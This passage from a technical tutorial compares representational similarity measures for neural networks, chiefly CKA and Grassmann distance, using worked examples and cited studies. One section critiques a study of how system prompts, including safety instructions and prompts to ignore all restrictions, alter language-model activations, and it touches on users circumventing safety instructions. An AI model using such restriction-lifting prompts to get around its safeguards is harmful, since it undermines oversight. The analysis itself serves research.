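where λₖ is the eigenvalue of the replaced component. The loss of similarity is therefore proportional to the square of that component's variance. Simulations on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains matched the formula closely.

Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 10 and ten components with a variance of 1. Replacing the strong component with noise lowers CKA to 0.09. Replacing all ten weak components, which have the same total variance, lowers it only to 0.91.

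Cloos and colleagues compared CKA with angular Procrustes similarity, which is based on the angle that remains between two datasets after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The cosine of this angle, called normalised Bures similarity, falls in proportion to the variance of the replaced component, not to the square of that variance. In the example, it would be about 0.5 in both cases.

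They also started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a brain recording. The highest-variance component emerged first. Weaker components emerged at much higher scores under CKA than under Procrustes, so CKA can be high before they appear.

These missing components can carry information about the task. In one of the experiments that produced the recordings, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their colour or their direction of motion. Cloos and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which task the monkey was doing. For the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, synthetic data gave the classifier less information than the real recordings did, even when the CKA between the two was close to 1.

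The threshold for a good score depended on the measure and the dataset. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which synthetic data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. A Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for these recordings, but for the frontal eye field, a good score had to be above 0.8.

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which components emerge in these experiments may partly reflect the optimisation method. But the formula for replacing a component involves no optimisation, and it supports the same conclusion. Davari and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, who removed low-variance components from network activations. CKA hardly changed, even when the removal significantly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on those activations.

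A practical remedy is to report Procrustes similarity alongside CKA. Cloos and colleagues optimised both measures at once on the frontal eye field data and found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a much lower Procrustes score. Converting CKA to an angle by taking its arccosine also makes it somewhat more sensitive to weak components.

### Irrelevant noise

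A strong pattern can be unrelated to the network's task. Suppose Model A gains a third unit with activations of 3, 3, −3 and −3 on the four inputs and outgoing weights of zero. The model's outputs stay the same, but its CKA with the original is only 0.08.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* derives how far noise can lower CKA. One layer contains k meaningful patterns, and the other contains the same patterns plus random noise in many further dimensions. As the noise gets stronger, CKA falls to at most about √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 patterns and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. This happens because independent noise in many dimensions makes every input about equally unrelated to every other, so the noisy layer's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity matrix has a small cosine similarity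 with a Gram matrix that contains only a few patterns.

This mattered for the paper's method, which trains a recurrent network to solve a task in a new way by penalising its similarity to an earlier network. If the penalty were based on CKA, training could produce a network that kept the old solution and added irrelevant activity. The paper instead penalises how well weighted sums of the new network's units predict the old network's activations. If the old solution is still present, this prediction is perfect, however much noise is added. Prediction in the opposite direction has the same weakness as CKA, because the old network's activations don't predict the noise, so the share of variance explained falls to k/n, or 0.01 in the example.

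### Duplicated and unequally scaled features

CKA can also be low when neither layer contains anything that the other lacks. Suppose two layers have the same two independent features. In the first layer, feature 1 has M times the variance of feature 2, and in the second layer it is the other way round. Their CKA is

2M / (M² + 1)

*Contravariance Theory* gives a formula for two representations related by an invertible linear map. Its value is 0.20 when M is 10 and 0.02 when M is 100. Redundant units have a similar effect, because M identical copies of a unit contribute as much to the Gram matrix as one unit with M times the variance.

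The paper proposes two variants, "axis-quotiented" and "balanced" CKA, to correct for rescaling and redundancy. Whether to use such a correction depends on what we want to know. Scaling is irrelevant to whether two layers contain the same features, but it matters if we are asking which features are prominent.

In a harsher test, Davari and colleagues multiplied the points from their two cubes by random invertible matrices. CKA dropped to 0 even when the matrices' entries were small. They point out that Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about wide layers does not apply when there are more inputs than units, as is often the case in the last layers of a classifier. In such cases, they see no reason to rule out measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps.

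### Small perturbations

A cosine is almost flat around its maximum, so small differences between two Gram matrices hardly affect CKA. Multiplying Model A's first unit by 1.1 gives a CKA of 0.9955 with the original, and multiplying it by 1.01 gives 0.99995. The first change is 10 times as large as the second but lowers CKA by about 90 times as much.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove a general bound. If X is the centred representation matrix and E is the change to it, then

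1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

A small perturbation E changes CKA only to second order in ‖E‖, because its first-order effects on the numerator and denominator cancel.

Their study shows how this can make a high score harder to interpret. They used CKA to measure how system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's query, change the activations of 17 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA with the same model without a system prompt was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50.3% of layers on average. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts.

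But the prompts detectably changed the activations in every layer. Usama and Chang trained linear classifiers to identify which of five types of prompt a model had received, based on how its activations differed from those without a prompt. Mean accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing, and it exceeded 85% at every layer. CKA in the same models ranged from 0.88 to 1.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety instructions but do not deeply act on them, and suggest that this is a reason users can so often circumvent them. The second-order bound allows a different explanation. Safety instructions might cause a small change along a direction that has a large effect on later layers. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request.

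They tested whether the layers with low CKA affect behaviour. They replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with activations from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing activations in the most changed layers altered the output more. However, the test used coding queries and measured how much of the answer looked like code. The result supports their method for prompts that affect format, but it does not show that a small change in CKA is unimportant for refusals.

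They also found that instructions to be safe and instructions to ignore all restrictions had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with a mean correlation of 0.997. They take this to mean that the two kinds of instruction engage the same pathways. But two instructions could push activations in opposite directions and still have matching profiles, because a second-order effect is nearly the same size when the perturbation is reversed. For example, multiplying Model A's first unit by 0.9 instead of 1.1 gives a CKA of 0.9945 instead of 0.9955.

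High scores are common in other work too. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), CKA stayed high throughout a transformer after the researchers removed up to 40% of the connections in one layer. They infer that the removal had little effect on the activations. This is reasonable for the dominant patterns, but CKA alone cannot rule out a small change that affects the output. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) compares consecutive layers to find the boundaries between groups of similar layers. The values were often so uniformly high that dips between groups were hard to see, which the paper attributes to gradual transitions.

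Converting CKA to an angle makes small differences easier to compare. The two changes to Model A, by factors of 1.1 and 1.01, give angles of 5.4 and 0.57 degrees, so the tenfold difference between the changes is visible again. The angle does not show whether a change matters to the network, and finding that out still requires a test of the network's behaviour.

### The choice of inputs

CKA depends on how often each kind of input appears. If inputs 1 and 2 are each nine times as common as inputs 3 and 4, the CKA between Models A and B rises from 0.71 to 0.91. It rises because most of the variance now comes from the contrast between inputs 1 and 2, which both models represent, so Model B's failure to distinguish input 1 from input 3 lowers CKA less.

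CKA can also be high partly because the networks receive the same inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained network. In the early layers, the other two networks both had relatively high CKA with the normal classifier. Yet the three networks had very different filters (the small patterns of weights that convolutional layers apply across an image), and their early activations were not equally useful for classifying the images. A likely explanation is that early layers, even random ones, preserve many of the relations among the input images.

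CKA reveals differences between networks better on some inputs than on others. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) tested two ways of altering training images before measuring CKA. CKA was less informative when the images had only slight pixel noise, particularly for networks that had fitted their training data almost perfectly. It was more informative when pairs of images were blended, and the exact distribution of blending proportions made little difference. Networks that fit the same training images probably also agree on near-copies of them, whereas none of them has learned to classify blends.

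The number of inputs also affects CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured CKA between vision models on increasingly large samples of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Linear CKA and most RBF versions stabilised at 10,000 images, or ten per class. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance needed 30,000. The paper's explanation is that local measures depend more on the fine details of particular images.

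A score that is stable within one dataset may still change on another. The same paper's title indicates that the models' training objective drives how consistent their similarities are across datasets. A claim that two models are similar in general therefore needs evidence from more than one kind of input.

### Checks on a CKA score

Several inexpensive checks can catch these problems:

- Use the spectral form to calculate how much each pair of patterns contributes to the numerator. If one pair supplies nearly all of it, the score is really about that pattern.
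- Leave out the inputs with the longest centred activation vectors and compute CKA again. In the five-input example, removing the shared outlier brings the score back down from 0.98 to 0.71.
- Recompute the score on random subsets of the inputs, then on a different dataset. For linear CKA, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* used 500 random resamples of 10,000 images each.
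- If CKA is low, try to predict each layer's activations from the other's with linear regression, and test the predictions on new inputs. Good prediction in both directions suggests unequal scaling or duplication. Good prediction in only one direction suggests that one layer contains additional activity, which may or may not be noise.
- If CKA is high, add Procrustes similarity and train a classifier on each layer to extract the information of interest. When comparing two states of one network, swap activations between them and measure the effect on the relevant behaviour.
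- Compare the score with those for random data and for shuffled inputs, and use a debiased estimator. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend all three because ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated data when units far outnumber inputs.

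## Grassmann distance as a measure of directional alignment

CKA depends on how strong each pattern is, so a single strong pattern can determine the score. Grassmann distance uses strength only to select the p strongest patterns from each network, then measures the angles between the two subspaces they span. The distance is 0 if the subspaces coincide, and largest if every pattern in one is perpendicular to every pattern in the other.

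### Subspaces as points on a manifold

A p-dimensional subspace consists of all the weighted sums of p independent vectors. It is a line through the origin if p is 1 and a plane through the origin if p is 2. Edelman, Arias and Smith, in *The Geometry of Algorithms with Orthogonality Constraints*, define the Grassmann manifold as the set of all p-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space, so each point on the manifold is a subspace. For example, if p is 1 and n is 3, the manifold is the set of lines through the origin in three dimensions. Each line meets the unit sphere at two opposite points, so the manifold can be pictured as a sphere on which opposite points count as one.

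A subspace has many bases. Model A's plane in sample space has the basis (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), but (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) span the same plane. *Maximum volume coordinates for Grassmann interpolation* (Jensen and Zimmermann, 2025) explains that if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, UUᵀ is the same for every such basis. A distance between points on the manifold therefore does not depend on the order or signs of the patterns, or on any rotation among them.

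It takes p(n − p) numbers to specify a point on the manifold. A plane in the sample space of four inputs needs four numbers, and a ten-dimensional subspace in the sample space of 1,000 words needs 9,900.

### Principal angles and the distance

One angle describes how far apart two lines are, but comparing two p-dimensional subspaces takes p angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already found. Repeating this gives p angles between 0 and 90 degrees, each at least as large as the one before. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share.

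Suppose a third model, Model C, has two units, with activations (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four inputs. Its first pattern lies in Model A's plane, so the first principal angle between Models A and C is 0. The remaining direction in Model A's plane is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, −1, −1), so the second angle is 90 degrees.

The Grassmann distance combines the angles, measured in radians:

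d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₚ²)

The Grassmann distance is the geodesic distance between two points on the manifold, which is the length of the shortest path along it, like the distance between two cities along the Earth's surface. The maximum is (π/2)√p, reached when all p principal angles are 90 degrees. The distance between Models A and C is 1.57, and the maximum for two planes is 2.22.

Two p-dimensional subspaces can reach the maximum Grassmann distance, where all principal angles are 90 degrees, only if the space has at least 2p dimensions. Centring removes one dimension from sample space, so reaching the maximum takes at least 2p + 1 inputs. With four inputs, only three dimensions remain. Any two planes in three dimensions share a line, so the zero angle between Models A and C was unavoidable.

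Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, point out that any distance between p-dimensional subspaces that is unchanged by rotating the whole space must be a function of the principal angles. The subspace distances in use therefore summarise the same p angles in different ways.

### Computing the distance

Given two representation matrices X and Y with the same n inputs as rows, the computation has six steps:

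1. Centre both matrices.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keep the first p left singular vectors. This gives two tables, U and V, each with n rows and p columns.
3. Multiply them to get UᵀV, a p-by-p table whose cells are the cosines of the angles between individual patterns.
4. Compute the singular values of this table, which lie between 0 and 1.
5. Take the arccosine of each singular value to get the principal angles.
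6. Square the angles, add them up and take the square root.

Step 4 is necessary because the best match may be between combinations of patterns. Any unit vector in the first subspace can be written as Ua, where a is a unit vector of weights, and any unit vector in the second can be written as Vb, where b is also a unit vector. The cosine between them is aᵀ(UᵀV)b, and its maximum is the largest singular value of UᵀV.

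The scaled patterns are (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) for Model A and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for Model B. Both cells of the table UᵀV are 0.71, so each of Model A's patterns is at 45 degrees to Model B's. But the table's only singular value is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the principal angle is 0. Comparing the patterns one pair at a time would miss that Model B's pattern lies in the plane spanned by Model A's.

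CKA for the same two models is 0.71. The two results are consistent because CKA is lower when one model has a strong pattern that the other lacks, while the principal angle shows only that Model A can produce Model B's pattern.

### Directions in sample space and activation space

The vectors in this calculation belong to sample space, not activation space, so the two networks can have different widths. A direction such as (1, −1, 1, −1) contrasts inputs 1 and 3 with inputs 2 and 4. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) set out this view in *SVCCA*, where they treat a neuron as the vector of its responses to a dataset and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span.

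Hu and colleagues use Grassmann distance in this way to compare language models. Each row of their table represents one of about 1,000 words, and its entries are the changes in a model's activations when a prompt places that word in a different context. A small distance between two models means that the largest differences among words in how they respond to context are similar in both. Directions of activation change cannot be compared across models without common axes, so a small distance does not mean that the activations move in the same direction.

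Two networks have common axes when one is a modified version of the other. For example, a checkpoint (a saved copy of a network) and a fine-tuned (further trained) version of it have the same units in the same order. One can then apply the same steps to the right singular vectors, which have one entry per unit, and compare the subspaces in activation space.

Comparing subspaces in activation space and in sample space can give opposite results. Suppose that in a checkpoint only unit 1 is active, with responses (1, −1, 1, −1) to four samples. If fine-tuning changes its responses to (1, 1, −1, −1), the network uses the same unit for a different contrast, so the angle is 0 in activation space and 90 degrees in sample space. If fine-tuning instead moves the original responses to unit 2, the network uses a different unit for the same contrast, and the angle is 90 degrees in activation space and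 0 in sample space.

Studies of a single network often rely on these shared axes. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) cluster an image classifier's activation vectors and fit a subspace to each cluster, which they treat as a concept. They use Grassmann distance to describe how two concepts in the same network are related. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compare subspaces of a network's parameter space, which has one axis per parameter, at different stages of training.

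The activation-space calculation would still produce a number for two independently trained networks of equal width. That number would not measure the networks' similarity, because it would change if the units of one network were reordered.

### Canonical correlations and SVCCA

The cosines of the principal angles are the correlations that canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds between weighted sums of units in the two networks, where each new pair of sums is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A weighted sum of units is a vector in the subspace that the units span, and the correlation between two centred vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the i-th canonical correlation is cos θᵢ.

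SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, keeps the strongest patterns in each layer, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to those patterns and reports the average of the canonical correlations. If it kept the same p patterns, the Grassmann distance would be another summary of the same correlations.

Truncation matters because CCA alone doesn't show how many of a layer's directions are important. Raghu and colleagues give an example with three subspaces. The first has 50 dimensions, the second has those 50 plus 150 of noise, and the third has the same 50 plus 150 that are useful. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 between the first subspace and each of the others. If the noise is weak, discarding the weakest directions reduces the second subspace to the 50 dimensions it shares with the first, but leaves the third with 200.

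Raghu et al. (2017) tested whether the directions that SVCCA finds are important for a network's accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, and ranked the directions in corresponding layers. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the activations along 25 of the directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of them, with no retraining. Many more neurons were needed to do as well when they were chosen at random or by highest activation. So a small subspace can contain most of what a layer contributes to the task.

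A method that finds useful directions can still be poor at comparing whole layers. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, SVCCA did little better than guessing on convolutional networks. This is probably because SVCCA keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance, many of which are weak, and gives them all equal weight.

### Other ways to combine the angles

The table compares several measures, using Ye and Lim's names for the distances. The last two columns show two pairs of ten-dimensional subspaces with the same Grassmann distance. In one pair, nine directions match exactly and the tenth is perpendicular. In the other, all ten directions differ moderately.

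| Measure | Formula | Nine angles of 0°, one of 90° | Ten angles of 28.5° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grassmann (geodesic) | √Σ θᵢ² | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Procrustes | 2√Σ sin²(θᵢ/2) | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Chordal | √Σ sin² θᵢ | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Projection | sine of the largest angle | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Fubini–Study | arccos(cos θ₁ × … × cos θₚ) | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| Overlap (a similarity) | average of cos² θᵢ | 0.90 | 0.77 |

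The geodesic distance is never smaller than the Procrustes or chordal distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Grassmannian Learning*, explain that the geodesic follows the manifold, while the other two distances cut through the surrounding space, as a chord does between two points on a circle. The difference is negligible for small angles. For two lines 10 degrees apart, the geodesic distance is 0.1745, the Procrustes distance 0.1743 and the chordal distance 0.1736. The gap between the geodesic and chordal distances matters more at large angles, because the chordal distance depends on the sine of the angle, which levels off near 90 degrees, while the geodesic distance depends on the angle itself. The geodesic distance is therefore more sensitive than the chordal distance to differences among nearly perpendicular directions.

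The projection distance depends only on the worst-matched directions, so it reaches its maximum as soon as one direction in a subspace is perpendicular to the other subspace. It is useful for checking whether any direction is missing, but it is a poor summary of overall similarity. Fubini–Study distance has the same weakness because it depends on the product of the cosines of the angles, which is 0 if any cosine is 0. In simulations with random pairs of subspaces, Fernandez and colleagues found that measures of these two kinds quickly became uninformative as the number of dimensions grew, whereas measures that average over all the angles did not.

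Fernandez and colleagues preferred the overlap, partly because its expected value for random subspaces has a simple formula. The overlap also equals linear CKA when all p patterns are equally strong within each network. For example, both measures are 0.5 for models A and C.

Papers name these distances inconsistently. Fernandez and colleagues use "chordal distance" for what Ye and Lim call the Procrustes distance, and Zhang and colleagues use it for the same quantity up to a constant factor. Fernandez and colleagues also use "projection norm" for a family that includes Ye and Lim's chordal distance. A paper that reports a "chordal distance" therefore needs to give its formula.

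### Subspaces of different dimensions

Keeping only the patterns above some strength threshold will usually leave a different number of patterns for each network. If one subspace has k dimensions and the other has l, with k smaller than l, there are only k principal angles. Ye and Lim describe two ways to proceed in this case.

The first way to compare a k-dimensional subspace with a larger, l-dimensional one is to apply the usual Grassmann distance formula to the k principal angles between them. The result is provably both the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside the larger one, and the distance from the larger subspace to the nearest l-dimensional subspace that contains the smaller one. It equals 0 whenever one subspace contains the other, as with Models A and B.

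This quantity is not a true distance, because two subspaces can both be at distance 0 from a third without being at distance 0 from each other. For example, the lines along (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both lie in Model A's plane, so each is at distance 0 from it, but the angle between them is 45 degrees.

The second way is to count every missing angle as 90 degrees:

d = √((l − k)π²/4 + θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

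The second convention gives a true distance between subspaces of any dimensions. For Models A and B, this distance is 1.57, because Model A has one dimension that Model B lacks. In the example from Raghu and colleagues, the distance between the 50-dimensional subspace and the useful 200-dimensional one is 0 under the first convention and 19.2 under the second.

The first convention tests whether one network has all the patterns of the other, and the second tests whether they have the same patterns. Model B and a copy of Model A with its first unit multiplied by ten had nearly the same CKA with Model A, but the second convention also distinguishes between them. Multiplying the unit does not change the subspace, so the copy's Grassmann distance from Model A is 0, compared with 1.57 for Model B.

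### Choosing the number of dimensions

The choice of p can greatly change the result. Suppose two networks share their five strongest patterns exactly, and all their other patterns are perpendicular. The distance is 0 with p = 5, 3.51 (71% of the maximum) with p = 10, and 10.54 (95% of the maximum) with p = 50. Too large a p adds many angles between weak patterns to the sum, and these may be mostly noise, while too small a p leaves out patterns that matter.

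Hu and colleagues choose p by estimating the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby points can differ. They cite the two-nearest-neighbour method, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. The method works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest.
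2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each one let F be the share of points with a ratio no larger than it.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

This works because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. In a high-dimensional space, a slightly larger ball has much more room for a second neighbour, so the second neighbour is usually only a little farther away than the first. If the points have roughly constant density over this short range, the share of ratios below μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, whatever the density is. The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), which proposes a different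 estimator, gives the same relation as d = log 2 / log μ, where μ is now the median ratio.

Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and estimated the dimension as 13.91. For a 20-dimensional distribution with extreme outliers, they estimated 6.05 using all the points and 22.16 after excluding the 10% with the largest ratios.

The third test shows a problem with using this estimate for p. The test used points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and the estimate was 2.01. This is correct, because a small part of the roll is nearly flat, but a linear subspace needs three dimensions to contain the whole roll. Similarly, points spaced evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but need a two-dimensional subspace. Using p = 1 would arbitrarily keep one of two equally strong patterns. The intrinsic dimension can therefore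 be too low a choice for p if activations lie on a curved surface.

The estimate also depends on the number of inputs. As a dataset grows, neighbours get closer together, and the method begins to count small random variations as dimensions. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was close to 2 for samples of about 1,000 points, then rose for larger samples. They recommend repeating the calculation on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range in which the estimate is stable. Alessandro Laio, one of the original researchers, later helped develop an estimator that adapts to the scale of the data, described in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026).

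Methods that count linear patterns seem better suited to choosing the dimension p of a linear subspace. Examples are SVCCA's threshold of 99% of the variance and the rule based on principal components that Vielhaben and colleagues use. Neither gives a uniquely correct p, so it is safer to report the distance over a range of p.

### Unstable directions

Model A has two equally strong patterns, so its single strongest pattern is undefined. This makes the comparison with Model B at p = 1 very sensitive to small changes in Model A. Stretching Model A's activations by 1% along the diagonal where both units increase together makes its strongest pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), and the angle with Model B is 0 degrees. Stretching its first unit by 1% instead gives an angle of 45 degrees, and stretching by 1% along the other diagonal gives 90 degrees. After each of these changes, Model A still has a CKA of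 0.99995 with its original version.

The general result is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 for eigenvectors and Wedin extended to singular vectors in 1972. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. Let K be a centred Gram matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, and let E be a change to it. The angles between the old and new leading p-dimensional subspaces satisfy

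√Σ sin² θᵢ ≤ 2√p ‖E‖ / (λₚ − λₚ₊₁)

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. The left side is the chordal distance. The bound is proportional to the size of the change and inversely proportional to the gap between eigenvalues, as the textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) notes.

The only eigenvalue gap that affects the bound is the one at the cut-off. If a network has eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 4.9, and ‖E‖ is 0.2, the bound at p = 1 is 0.08, so the strongest pattern can turn by at most 4.6 degrees. At p = 2 the bound is 5.7, which is useless because the chordal distance between two planes can't exceed 1.41. At p = 3 the second and third patterns are both in the subspace, so the small gap between them no longer affects the bound.

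A change smaller than the eigenvalue gap can make the new leading subspace perpendicular to the old one. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the leading eigenvalues are all 3, the rest are all 1, and a change with ‖E‖ just over 1, about half the gap, has this effect.

These are worst cases, and random noise often moves the subspace less. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that the classical bound cannot be improved in general, but prove a better one for moderate eigenvalue gaps when the change is unrelated to the original matrix. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) describes similar improvements for random noise added to a low-rank matrix.

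A large Grassmann distance may come from a poor choice of the cut-off p. Before concluding that two networks use different patterns, one can list the eigenvalues of both around position p. If the gap between eigenvalues p and p+1 is small in either network, repeating the calculation with slightly higher and lower values of p can show whether the distance depends on that choice. If the distance changes sharply, it is weak evidence that the networks use different patterns.

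### Equal weight for weak and strong patterns

Once a pattern is among the p strongest, its strength no longer affects the Grassmann distance. In the earlier example of two networks that each have one strong and one weak pattern, CKA was almost 1 if they shared only the strong pattern and almost 0 if they shared only the weak one. With p = 2, the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees in both cases, and the Grassmann distance is 1.57.

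Grassmann distance gives weak patterns the same weight as strong ones. This is useful if a weak pattern, which would barely affect CKA, might carry important information, but it is a disadvantage if the weak patterns are noise. A Grassmann distance should therefore be reported with the singular values, so readers can see whether the p-th pattern is nearly as strong as the first or a thousand times weaker.

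Without truncation, the distance would be 0 between any two layers that each span all of sample space, a problem Kornblith and colleagues identified for wide layers. Truncation avoids this but makes the distance depend partly on strength again, since stretching the activations can change which patterns are among the strongest p. Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in their own networks, where batch normalisation, which rescales each unit, slightly reduced the SVCCA similarity between neighbouring layers because it changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

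### Comparing distances across dimensions

Grassmann distances for different values of p are on different scales. The maximum is 3.14 for p = 4, 7.85 for p = 25 and 15.71 for p = 100. A distance of 3 therefore means almost no alignment at p = 4 but close alignment at p = 25.

Dividing by (π/2)√p puts every distance between 0 and 1, but the results still aren't fully comparable, because the typical angles between random subspaces also depend on p and on the number of inputs. If a method estimates p separately for each pair of networks, a ranking by raw distance may partly reflect differences in p. Hu and colleagues report how far a distance falls below a threshold from shuffled data. This margin accounts for chance, but its scale still depends on p.

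### The effect of a large mean

Centring is as important for Grassmann distance as for CKA. Without it, the average activation vector m acts as an extra pattern with nearly the same value for every input. Its squared singular value, about n‖m‖² for n inputs, is often larger than that of any other pattern. If two networks both have large means, their strongest directions will therefore both be close to (1, 1, …, 1), whatever the networks have learned.

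Suppose one model has a single unit with activations (1, −1, 1, −1) and another has a single unit with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). The angle between them is 90 degrees. If each model also has a second unit with an activation of 5 for every input, then without centring, the constant pattern has a singular value of 10 and the original pattern has a singular value of 2. At p = 1 the distance falls from 1.57 to 0, which suggests perfect alignment even though the models share only the constant unit.

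The error shrinks as p grows, because the mean affects only about one of the angles. If ten angles would otherwise all be 90 degrees, setting one to 0 lowers the distance from 4.97 to 4.71.

Hu and colleagues describe applying the singular value decomposition to their table of displacements without centring it first, although their version of CKA includes centring. If a change of context moves all words partly in one direction, the average displacement could produce a nearly constant pattern across words in every model. One of the principal angles would then be close to 0 even if the models moved individual words in unrelated ways. Shuffling the words does not alter a constant pattern, so their comparison with shuffled data partly corrects for this. Subtracting the column means before the decomposition would remove the problem with little extra computation.

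## When to use each measure

CKA and Grassmann distance can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two networks, although one can compute both from a single table of overlaps between the networks' patterns.

### One table of overlaps

The overlaps uᵢ · vⱼ from the spectral form of CKA make up a table with one row per pattern of the first network and one column per pattern of the second.

CKA depends on the whole table and weights each pattern by its eigenvalue. Grassmann distance depends only on the first p rows and columns, which correspond to the p strongest patterns in each network. It weights those patterns equally, whatever their eigenvalues.

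### Two cases of disagreement

Three models with two units each show how far apart the two measures can be.

| Input | Model D | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) | (5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (−5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 5) | (−5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (5, −0.5) | (0.5, −5) | (5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −5) | (−5, 0.5) |

Model D has a strong pattern (eigenvalue 100) that contrasts inputs 1 and 3 with inputs 2 and 4, and a weak pattern (eigenvalue 1) that contrasts inputs 1 and 2 with inputs 3 and 4. Model E has the same two patterns with their strengths swapped. Model F has the same strong pattern as Model D, but its weak pattern contrasts inputs 1 and 4 with inputs 2 and 3, and is perpendicular to both of Model D's patterns.

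For Models D and E, each pattern in one model has an overlap of 1 with a pattern in the other, but every match pairs a strong pattern with a weak one:

CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 200 / 10,001 = 0.02

With p = 2, the two models span the same plane, so both principal angles are 0 and the Grassmann distance is 0.

For Models D and F, the only overlap that isn't 0 is the one between the two strong patterns:

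CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999

The principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so the Grassmann distance is 1.57 out of a possible 2.22.

Both measures are correct in both cases. By using different weights, a later layer can compute exactly the same weighted sums from Model D as from Model E, but the distances between inputs are very different. Input 1 is 1 unit from input 3 and 10 units from input 2 in Model D, but 10 units from input 3 and 1 unit from input 2 in Model E. The distance between any two inputs in Model D is within 0.05 of the distance between the same two inputs in Model F. However, Model D's second unit separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, which no weighted sum of Model F's units can do.

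Grassmann distance no longer disagrees with CKA if we keep only the strongest pattern of each model. At p = 1, the distance is 1.57 between Models D and E, the maximum for one dimension, and 0 between Models D and F. The choice of p can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure.

### Agreement between linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give another way to see the difference, using linear readouts (weighted sums of a layer's units). Suppose we assign a random target number to each input and, for each network, choose the weights that make the readout agree best with the targets, subject to a penalty. We then measure how well the two networks' readouts agree, and average over many sets of random targets.

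Harvey and colleagues prove that if the penalty is on the squared weights, the normalised average agreement equals linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the readout itself, the result is the average squared canonical correlation.

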